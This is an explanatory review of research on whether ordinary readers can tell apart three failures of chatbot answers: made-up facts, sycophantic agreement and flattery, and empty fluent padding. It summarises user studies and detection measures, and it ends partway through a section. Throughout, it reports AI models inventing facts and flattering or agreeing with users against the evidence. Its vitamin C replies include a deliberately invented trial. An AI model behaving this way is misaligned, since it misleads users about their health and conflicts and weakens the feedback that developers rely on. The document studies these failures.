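# Can non-expert users tell confabulation, sycophancy and empty fluency apart from text alone?

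## What are the three failures, and what would count as telling them apart?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a vast amount of earlier writing. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to ask about health, work, law and their private lives. The answers are nearly always grammatical and usually sound confident, whether or not they are any good. Readers therefore don't get the warning that bad spelling would give them in a leaflet.

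Three failures in model answers have drawn particular attention. The model may make up a fact, which researchers call confabulation or, more loosely, hallucination. It may agree with or praise the user where an independent judgement would not, which they call sycophancy. Or it may write smooth paragraphs with almost no content. This last failure has no settled name, but "empty fluency" describes it well enough.

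Developers use readers' ratings and complaints to train and monitor their models, which is partly why it matters whether ordinary readers can tell these failures apart. A developer who learns only that people disliked an answer does not know whether to work on the model's factual accuracy, its deference to users or its padding.

### Confabulation

"Hallucination" is a more common term than "confabulation". In machine learning, it first referred to a system filling in details that its input didn't support, but researchers now use it for a wide range of factual failures. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls one subset of these failures "confabulation". The word comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections, without intending to deceive.

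In their narrow sense, a confabulation is a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the random part of how the model chooses words). Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein (G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D).

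This leaves out much of what people call hallucination. A model that consistently repeats a popular misconception from its training data is wrong, but its error isn't arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces because they earn it a reward in training. They argue that all these cases have similar symptoms but different mechanisms, so grouping them together is unhelpful.

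Their test for confabulation follows from the definition. They put the same question to a model several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers scatter across the groups. For example, the protein STARD10 transports lipids, but when asked what it does, one model variously answered that it regulates a cell-growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the recombination of chromosomes and the breakdown of fats. Each answer could pass for a line from a textbook, and a reader who sees only one cannot observe the scatter that makes it a confabulation in the narrow sense. The reader may still notice that a specific claim looks made up, and studies of readers have to use that looser definition.

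### Sycophancy

Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of the powerful for one's own advantage. According to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers mostly leave out the motive and treat sycophancy as a pattern of approval-seeking output that arises when developers train models on human feedback, but they disagree about the rest of the definition.

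Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by what a response defers to and how. A response can defer to the user's position, which may be verifiable (a factual claim) or subjective (an opinion), or to the user as a person, which covers traits (such as abilities) and emotions. It can do either explicitly, by agreeing or praising, or implicitly, through framing, tone and omission. These distinctions give eight categories. Forty-four of the papers fall into one category, models that contradict a correct answer to match a user's error. Only one paper covers implicit deference to a user's traits, such as quietly lowering the standard for someone's work.

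Benchmarks use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours, so two rankings can conflict and both be correct. SycEval, which measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers. ELEPHANT, which is built around personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic.

The same team then surveyed 106 researchers, each with at least one paper on sycophancy or a related subject. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after the user objects scored highest, at 2.13, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, deferential language 0.21, and mirroring the user's writing style −0.27.

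The experts disagreed more than those averages suggest. The consistency of their ratings, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for the average of the whole panel but 0.18 for a single expert. Another panel of this size would probably put the behaviours in much the same order, but any two of its experts might differ widely. The experts rated explicit and implicit forms about equally when the behaviour concerned the user's position (1.13 and 1.20). When it concerned the user as a person, they recognised the explicit forms (1.15) but were close to neutral on the implicit ones (0.14). That last contrast is somewhat fragile, because it held when the team reduced the ratings to a yes or no but lost statistical significance when they counted all negative ratings as neutral.

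This is a problem for studies of ordinary readers. Many specialists would agree with a reader who sees nothing sycophantic in softened criticism, so a study that marks her wrong is partly measuring whether she shares its definition. Recent papers have taken opposite approaches to the problem. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with five degrees of validation, measured from the user's point of view, though somebody must still decide at which degree validation becomes sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no label, but adopts a deliberately tight definition and applies it to one unseen response at a time. A reader with a single answer in front of her is in a similar position. Most earlier measures instead score a model over a whole test set, often by comparing its answers with and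 without a user's opinion in the question.

### Empty fluency

The usual starting point for empty fluency is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which argues that the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things really are. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator does not much care what his audience believes about American history; he wants them to think he is a patriot. What he says may be true, because on this account bullshit need not be false.

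However, indifference to truth is different from lack of content, and Frankfurt's essay discusses both. He likens bullshit to hot air, speech that conveys no more information than breathing out. But he does not accept a dictionary's use of "nonsense" and "trivial" to define it. A salesman who quotes a battery life without caring whether the figure is right has still told the customer something definite, and if it is right, the customer is better informed. Conversely, a tired official may, in good faith, write a page with no content.

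The distinction matters because indifference is a fact about the producer, and readers see only the text. G. A. Cohen made roughly this complaint in *Deeper into Bullshit*. He separated Frankfurt's activity-centred notion from an output-centred one, in which the defect lies in the text whatever the author's state of mind. He focused on writing so obscure that it cannot be made clear without becoming a different statement. His test is to add or remove a "not" and see whether the statement becomes less plausible. "Wellness is a journey, not a destination" does badly on this test, since the reverse sounds about as wise.

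Cohen claimed only that failing the test is enough to show that a sentence is unclear, and a lot of chatbot padding would pass it. "Good nutrition supports your immune system" is clear, and its negation is plainly false, but the reader already knew it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a definition closer to this case. It describes "empty rhetoric" as fluent, superficially persuasive text that offers no factual insight and nothing to act on. The paper also proposes a Bullshit Index, which compares a model's claims with its internal estimate of what is true, but readers can't see that estimate. Even under the paper's definition, whether text is empty depends on the question it answers. A paragraph on sleep and vegetables is empty as a reply to a question about a dose, but useful to someone who wants general advice on staying well.

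### One question, four answers

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure vitamin C prevents colds, so how much should I take?" For most people, taking vitamin C every day does little or nothing to prevent colds, though it may make them slightly shorter. Here are four possible replies, which include a trial invented for this example.

| Reply | Text | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "For most people daily vitamin C doesn't prevent colds, though it may shorten them a little. Adults need roughly 75 to 90 mg a day, which food usually covers, and should stay below 2,000 mg." | None |
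| Invented trial | "It doesn't prevent them. In a 2019 Norwegian trial, 4,212 nurses took 1,000 mg a day and caught as many colds as nurses on a placebo. The usual 75 to 90 mg is enough." | Confabulation |
| Agreeing | "You're right, vitamin C is a great way to keep colds away. Take 1,000 mg every morning." | Sycophancy |
| General wellness | "Staying well in winter is all about balance. Good food, rest and healthy habits work together to support your immune system, and everyone's needs are different." | Empty fluency |

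The reply with the invented trial reaches the right conclusion, so a reader who knows the facts about vitamin C may well accept it. It is also the most impressive of the four replies, because its precise numbers look like evidence.

The agreeing reply is false, and a reader might reasonably call it a hallucination. It is sycophantic because the falsehood came from the user. If the model would tell a neutral questioner the same thing, it has learned a popular misconception, which is neither sycophancy nor confabulation in the narrow sense. The text would be identical in both cases.

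Nothing in the wellness reply is untrue, but it gives no dose and leaves the user's mistaken premise uncorrected. Ye and colleagues classify carrying on a conversation without correcting a flawed premise as sycophancy, so by their scheme the reply is sycophantic as well as empty. If the reply claiming that Norwegian nurses on vitamin C caught 40% fewer colds opens with "You're right", the model has both made up a trial and used it to agree with the user. A fair test must therefore let readers mark each defect as present or absent, rather than make them assign each answer to one of three categories.

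### What the reader has to go on

A non-expert here is someone with neither specialist knowledge of the answer's subject nor training in evaluating model output. The first condition depends on the topic, so a pharmacist is an expert on the vitamin C replies but a non-expert on a reply about tenancy law. Using chatbots often does not make someone an expert in this sense.

"Text alone" means the user's question, the model's answer and whatever the reader already knows. It rules out searching the web, opening a cited source, asking the model again and reading its conversations with other users. Each restriction removes evidence that would settle a case. A search would fail to find the Norwegian trial, and a second answer might move it to Denmark. A conversation with a user who doubts vitamin C would show whether the model changes its answer to suit the person asking.

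People who catch chatbots out in daily life often rely on evidence beyond the text of a single answer. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users judged by the wording, such as superlatives in the opening line. Others gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot, watched for reversals between answers, proposed a business idea they knew to be bad, or posed as a different person. These reports come from people who were already suspicious, so they don't show how often a typical reader notices a problem. But they suggest that users' success in daily life is a poor guide to how well they would do with text alone.

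### Noticing, naming and resisting

Three abilities are easy to confuse. Detection means noticing that an answer is defective, diagnosis means identifying the defect, and resistance to influence means not letting the answer sway one's beliefs or actions.

A reader can detect a problem without diagnosing it correctly, and neither detection nor diagnosis determines whether the answer influences her. One reader may distrust the Norwegian trial because the reply "sounds pushy", which is detection with the wrong diagnosis. Another may recognise "You're right" as flattery, enjoy it, and still buy the tablets. A third may notice nothing but take no vitamin C because she dislikes pills. Asking readers whether they spotted the problem therefore doesn't measure influence, so researchers need to compare what people believe or do after a defective answer with what they believed before, or with what similar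 people do after a sound one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated detection from diagnosis in *Beyond Accuracy*, an experiment on AI judges. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Some recommendations broke one criterion, for instance by naming an expensive restaurant to someone on a budget. Rejecting a bad recommendation counted as a hit, and as a "right-reason hit" only if the judge named the broken criterion. The models did both nearly perfectly, and 98% of their hits were for the right reason. But the models could always see the review that exposed the error, which a person with text alone cannot. We can therefore infer little about human readers from the result, though the scoring method can still be used to test them.

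### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of defective answers that a reader rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that she wrongly rejects. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who supervise AI, combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

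Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, the middle, and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The underlying assumptions are that every answer seems dubious to the reader to some degree, that these impressions form one bell curve for sound answers and another of equal width for defective ones, and that she rejects any answer that seems more dubious than her own cut-off. d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, so a d' of zero means she cannot tell sound answers from defective ones.

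A reader who rejects 50% of defective answers and 10% of sound ones has a d' of 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.28. A second reader who rejects 90% of defective answers and 50% of sound ones has the same d', 1.28 − 0. He is more suspicious than the first reader but no better at telling defective answers from sound ones. A third reader who tosses a coin has the same 50% hit rate as the first, but his false alarm rate is also 50%, so his d' is zero. A reader who rejects everything catches every defect but also rejects every sound answer.

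So we can learn very little from a hit rate alone, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. The hit rate stayed above 99% across their five judges in every condition. But the most susceptible judge's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendation came with a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it.

A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z. A common remedy is to replace 0% with 0.5/n and 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, so a perfect score on 20 answers becomes 97.5%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses this remedy for people spotting hazards in pictures.

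False alarms also matter more when defects are rare. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are defective. The reader with a 50% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate rejects 50 of the defective answers and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so nearly two thirds of her rejections are mistaken.

The same arithmetic works for diagnosis if each label gets its own hit rate and false alarm rate. A reader who writes "hallucination" beside every answer she dislikes will correctly label all the confabulations she catches. But her false alarm rate for that label, counted over the sycophantic and empty answers, will show that she isn't telling the failures apart.

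## How often do readers notice a made-up answer?

In the experiment with the clearest figures, readers rejected about half of the obvious fabrications they saw and a quarter of the subtle ones. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) took 54 general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 wrote a genuine answer to each question, which the researchers checked against other sources. They then told the model that it was playing a game it could win by making things up, and had it write two false versions of each answer, a "minor" one with subtle fabrications and a "major" one with obvious fabrications. For example, the genuine answer gave Napoleon's height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor version as 5 feet 4, and the major version as 7 feet 2.

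The 419 participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each saw 18 questions with one answer apiece, six of each type. About half were also warned with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. All participants could click like, dislike or share, and then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), where 3 meant "unsure". In the table, "rejected" means a rating of 1 or 2 and "accepted" means 4 or 5.

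| Answer | Warning | Mean rating | Rejected | Unsure | Accepted | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 3.97 | 9% | 19% | 72% | 71% | 10% |
| Genuine | Yes | 4.00 | 8% | 20% | 72% | 71% | 10% |
| Subtly false | No | 3.27 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| Subtly false | Yes | 3.13 | 32% | 22% | 46% | 49% | 30% |
| Grossly false | No | 2.56 | 48% | 24% | 27% | 36% | 44% |
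| Grossly false | Yes | 2.30 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 32% | 52% |

On average, the readers ranked the three types of answer in the right order, but ranking answers is much easier than catching a false one. Subtle fabrications lowered the mean rating by 0.7 of a point. A researcher can detect that difference by averaging over hundreds of readers, but the mean was still on the "accurate" side of the scale. A user who asks how tall Napoleon was gets only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

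Accepting some of those answers is also more reasonable than it looks. A subtly false answer is mostly true, so "somewhat accurate" arguably describes it fairly, but the scoring counts that rating as a miss. And because TruthfulQA collects questions that people tend to get wrong, a planted error may match what the reader already believed. For example, an answer that gives Napoleon's height as 5 feet 4 fits the popular idea that he was short.

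Likes and dislikes followed the accuracy ratings fairly closely, but subtly false answers shown without a warning still got more than twice as many likes as dislikes, and more than a third of readers liked the gross fabrications. The warning increased dislikes of false answers but had no significant effect on likes or shares. Readers clicked these buttons before rating each answer's accuracy, so that the accuracy question wouldn't influence their clicks. But after the first answer they knew the question was coming, so they probably paid more attention to truth than someone who clicks a thumbs-up at home.

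### Were the readers really guessing?

Nahar and colleagues describe detection without the warning as near or below chance. They put chance at 40% because two of the five ratings count as correct.

This is a poor benchmark because a reader with no idea whether an answer is true doesn't pick at random. She can choose "unsure", the honest reply, but that counts as a failure. If she generally trusts chatbots, she may choose "somewhat accurate" every time and score 0% on false answers and 100% on genuine ones.

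Without the warning, the readers rejected 25% of the subtle fabrications and 9% of the genuine answers. Based on the pooled hit and false alarm rates, d', which measures how well readers distinguished fabrications from genuine answers, was roughly 0.7 for subtle fabrications and 1.3 for gross ones. So the readers could tell true from false to some extent, but they were reluctant to call anything inaccurate, even though two thirds of the answers they saw were false.

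The warning helped readers tell false answers from genuine ones, rather than only making them more suspicious. Rejections of false answers rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, while rejections of genuine answers stayed at 8 or 9%. This raised d' to about 0.9 and 1.6. The improvement was modest, since warned readers still accepted nearly half of the subtle fabrications.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, ran a similar experiment with 599 people and two models newer than GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again using TruthfulQA questions. Readers rated the genuine answers about 0.8 of a point higher than the false ones on a five-point scale. Each reader saw equal numbers of both, and the overall mean was 3.50, so the false answers must have averaged about 3.1. That is close to the 2024 result for subtle fabrications. The comparison is loose because the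 questions and the wording of the scale changed, but it gives no sign that readers have become much better or worse at spotting false answers.

The gap was smaller for people with a strong "need for cognitive closure", a dislike of ambiguity that the team measured with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". It was 0.72 points for people well above average on this trait and 0.93 points for people well below it.

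### How much depends on knowing the subject

The 2024 team chose not to ask participants whether they already knew the answers, because the question would have drawn attention to accuracy. The results therefore don't show whether readers knew Napoleon's height or just thought the answer sounded wrong. When the team asked participants why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense.

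In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring the effect of knowledge. They took health questions from three existing collections and instructed GPT-3.5 to write plausible but wrong answers to most of them. Thirty lay people and 30 people with a degree in health or medicine then judged 500 question-and-answer pairs, with three people from each group judging each pair. The researchers also gave the task to several language models, including GPT-4.

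About three quarters of the answers in the full benchmark are false, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Lay people judged between 51% and 67% of the answers correctly, depending on the collection, but somebody who rejected every answer would have scored about 74%. A fairer measure averages the share of false answers that the judge rejects and the share of sound answers that the judge accepts. Anyone who cannot tell false answers from sound ones scores 0.5 on this measure.

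| Questions | Lay people | Health or medicine graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (short questions written by medical experts) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| MedicationQA (consumers' questions about drugs) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| LiveQA (longer questions from consumers) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Lay people did reasonably well on the short, clear questions in HealthQA. If the 500 pairs had the same mix of true and false answers as the whole benchmark, the figures imply that lay people rejected about 59% of the false answers and 9% of the sound ones. On the same assumption, they rejected about 47% of the false LiveQA answers and 39% of the sound ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Real users sent the LiveQA questions to the US National Library of Medicine. These questions average 42 words, include a good deal of personal detail, and probably resemble what people type into a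 chatbot more closely than "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?" does.

The graduates' advantage is harder to interpret because their scores don't measure judgments from text alone. When Agarwal and colleagues asked the graduates how they had reached their decisions, they mentioned looking things up on the NHS website, WebMD and similar sources as well as using what they knew. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its column is weak evidence about current models.

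There is also reason to doubt the study's labels. The researchers report near-perfect agreement between the graduates and the labels (0.83 after correcting for chance), but the same table of results shows the graduates judging only 59% to 81% of answers correctly. These figures seem hard to reconcile. The definition of hallucination is also broad. In one example, a question about what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum gets the answer "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." The researchers label this a hallucination because it fails to answer the question. A lay reader who found nothing made up in it would be marked wrong, although the answer is closer to empty fluency than to confabulation.

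### When the reader has just seen the truth

Readers do much better when they have the relevant facts. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues showed 27 people, mostly students, a photograph for six seconds. The participants then read a sentence about the photograph, shown one word at a time, and decided whether it matched. The team took these sentences from descriptions of 60 images written by a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, picking one sentence with a clear error and one without from each description.

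Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on whether the model had got an object, a property or a relation wrong. This implies that they wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct sentences. They missed roughly one in eight errors, even though the team had chosen clear errors and the participants were looking for them and had seen the photograph seconds earlier.

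The team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). When a participant went on to catch an error, the wrong word produced a stronger response than words in correct sentences. The difference appeared within about a tenth of a second, in a signal that researchers associate with attention. It continued in later signals linked to fitting a word's meaning into its context and re-evaluating the sentence. When the participant missed the error, the response did not differ significantly from that to correct text.

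The researchers also trained classifiers to tell wrong words from correct ones using the EEG alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 for errors the participant caught, when trained and tested on the same person. For missed errors, they scored 0.49 to 0.53.

The study is too small to show that a missed error leaves no trace in the brain. The researchers estimate that it could reliably detect only medium-to-large differences, and each participant missed only about seven of the 60 errors, which leaves little data to average. Still, the result makes it less likely that readers usually have a strong sense that something is wrong and then dismiss it. In most misses, the reader probably never noticed a problem.

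### What users say they look for

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all from Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% didn't know. One of those who didn't know wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% who said they hadn't can't rule it out either, because they may have missed hallucinations.

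Among people who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. While 38% said they always verified a model's output, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. These figures probably overstate how often people check, since some who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries without question.

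One selective checker described verifying answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This is a sensible way to save time, and it will catch obvious errors, such as a claim that Napoleon was 7 feet 2. But it misses all the errors that seem right, which are the ones that most need checking.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students similar questions. A little over half of the comments about detection described judging the answer directly, most often because it was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Nearly half described going beyond the text to verify it, such as by consulting lecture slides, running the code or asking the model again. Some students also counted answers that were too general, or that agreed with everything, as hallucinations, so their reports cover more than made-up facts.

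Both surveys are limited because people can describe only the errors they caught. People may also credit their intuition with these successes without ever learning of its failures.

### Fake news, expertise and fatigue

Research on AI-written news offers some further clues but is easy to misread. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news fragments on two separate sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The main finding, that people cannot tell machine-written text from human text, concerns the first slider. It has no direct bearing on confabulation, because who wrote a story does not determine whether it is true.

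People who said they were familiar with fake news did somewhat better on the second slider. Familiarity had a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy between people. Loth and colleagues call this domain expertise, but it is a self-rating about fake news in general, and a person who rates herself highly may know nothing about the subject of a given story.

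They also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". A tired reader may need less evidence to call a fragment fake, as well as being worse at telling fake from real. However, the study reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each, while also stating that every participant judged at least five fragments. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the figure of 30 is only tentative. Fatigue very likely has some effect, though, and people who use a chatbot for work can easily read more than 30 answers in a day.

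### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these experiments used errors that researchers had asked a model to produce, so the researchers knew exactly which answers were false and could compare true and false answers to the same question. But a model asked for a subtle falsehood may not produce the same kind of error as a model asked for a correct answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) makes this objection to test sets of deliberately induced errors, and instead draws its material from a collection of a million real conversations.

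It is unclear whether planted errors make detection rates too high or too low. They may be easier to catch than real ones, since the 2024 experiment's instructions for major fabrications called for "noticeable" ones. They may also be harder to catch, since a model told to keep a falsehood believable can disguise it, whereas a real confabulation is sometimes contradicted soon afterward in the same text.

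A little evidence comes from errors that models made unprompted. The EEG experiment used sentences with such errors, but they came from a small model, and the readers had seen the evidence. Nahar and colleagues (2026) also describe an earlier experiment with an AI persona that made up answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time. Users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. That is similar to the 50% acceptance of subtle fabrications in 2024, although acceptance depends on how much an answer influences users as well as whether they detect the error. A proper test would show unprompted errors from a current leading model to readers without access to the correct answer.

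Another limit of these studies is that they probably overstate how often readers notice made-up answers. In nearly all of them, the researchers asked people to judge whether text was accurate, and most of the text was machine-written. Participants in the 2024 experiment spent about 43 seconds on each answer. Someone who wants a quick fact so they can get on with something else may not consider whether it is true.

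### How often current models guess, and what that does to readers

How much this matters depends on how often readers encounter made-up answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

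The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). A month earlier, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

These rates differ from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 67 of every 100 questions, the best accuracy on the benchmark in about September 2026. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would answer roughly 19 of the other 33 wrongly, so more than one in five of its 86 answers would be wrong. With a rate of 4%, about one answer in 50 would be wrong. Everyday questions are easier than these, so the share of wrong answers in ordinary use should be lower, but the difference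 between models may well persist.

In the 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than genuine ones.

A low error rate also gives people less reason to stay alert. Nahar and colleagues note that a history of successful interactions may make users more tolerant of later errors. One respondent in Ryser and colleagues' survey reported 90 to 95% trust because the answers were usually very good. None of the experiments above varied the share of false answers to measure the effect on detection, but signal detection theory predicts that readers will miss a larger share of false answers when they are rare.

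Suppose a reader has a d' of 1.3, as for the gross fabrications in 2024, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. The rarer errors are, the stronger the evidence she should require before rejecting an answer. With the best cut-off, she catches 88% of false answers if two thirds of the answers are false, as in that experiment, about 38% if 22% are false, and about 1% if 2% are false. Someone asking about a drug dose should count a missed error as far worse than a false alarm, which would raise all of these figures.

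A high error rate keeps readers on their guard, but general suspicion also leads them to reject good answers along with bad ones. About half of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed said that hallucinations had reduced their trust in language models, and some had gone back to ordinary web searches. After seeing an example, one wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

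Readers are still better off with the more accurate model. In the example above, a reader who gets 1,000 answers from the model that is wrong 22% of the time accepts about 136 false ones. With the model that is wrong 2% of the time, she accepts about 20, nearly all of its errors.

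## Do users notice when an assistant is agreeing with them or flattering them?

Readers who doubt an invented fact can check it against what they already know, but this does little to expose sycophancy, because the assistant is repeating what they already believe. People who talk to a sycophantic chatbot often don't mention how agreeable it is, and they tend to rate it highly. But people who read someone else's conversation and are asked how sycophantic the chatbot was can judge it quite well.

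### Being told you were right

The largest experiments concern personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three of them with 2,405 people in the US, fixing their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply supported the poster. Participants read either that reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

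The table gives the difference that approval made, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

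Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to come back for advice. The tone of the reply made no significant difference to how far it changed people's view of the dispute. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but labelling it as AI-written did not significantly change its effect on their view.

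These results clearly show influence, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone noticed the sycophancy. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) includes the claim that participants "couldn't tell the difference" between sycophantic and objective replies. The closest figure to that claim is in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Cheng and colleagues asked participants for their written impressions of the AI, then used GPT-4o to find comments that called it objective, unbiased or neutral. Such comments came from 7% of people who got approval and 8% of those who got disapproval, and the difference was not significant.

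That count can't support so strong a claim, because more than nine in ten people did not mention objectivity, and they may have noticed the chatbot's bias without commenting on it. The comments do show that some people who had received one-sided approval described it, unprompted, as "fair" or "free from bias".

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked how objective the adviser seemed. Approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. Seeing the adviser as objective may have made them less wary, or the reply may have convinced them first and led them to call the adviser objective.

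The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants presumably deserved the approval they got and would have been right to see nothing wrong with it.

### Worse help, similar ratings

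Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, avoided that last problem by using a task with known errors. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two programs, each with four planted errors, and used a different chatbot for each program. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but when a student's question contained a misconception, one chatbot was inclined to endorse it and the other to correct it. The researchers didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

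With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance, compared with 5% with the agreeing one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The correcting chatbot shifted their confidence towards the truth, while the agreeing one had no significant effect. The number of statements that students got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the main harm to their beliefs was that their misplaced confidence went uncorrected.

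Despite this, students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed any differences, 12 students said no. Five mentioned differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot reinforcing their ideas. The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, combines the first two groups. With so few students, the share who would notice in a larger group could plausibly be from 15% to 50%.

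Students noticed some of the effects. They rated the correcting chatbot higher for helping them consider alternatives, and they thought their program had improved more with it. But several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the agreeing chatbot had been less useful because their own questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open-ended question. Even a student who saw that it "just validated my ideas" added that "it could have been the way I prompted". That doubt was reasonable, because each student had used the two chatbots on different programs.

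Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic seems to have done little to help students notice it. Twelve of the students said that chatbots they used in everyday life had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, four of those 12 noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. Familiarity with the subject didn't predict noticing either, although all the students were near-beginners. One of them said that wrong answers are easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field", but that here it was impossible to tell.

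### Flattery is easier to spot than agreement

The agreeing chatbot in that experiment was not especially gushing. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied agreement and flattery separately. In that study, 224 people in the US talked about driverless cars for about six minutes with an agent built on GPT-4o. After hearing the user's opinion, the agent either took the user's side or kept presenting both sides. It also either praised the user warmly or kept a neutral, professional tone.

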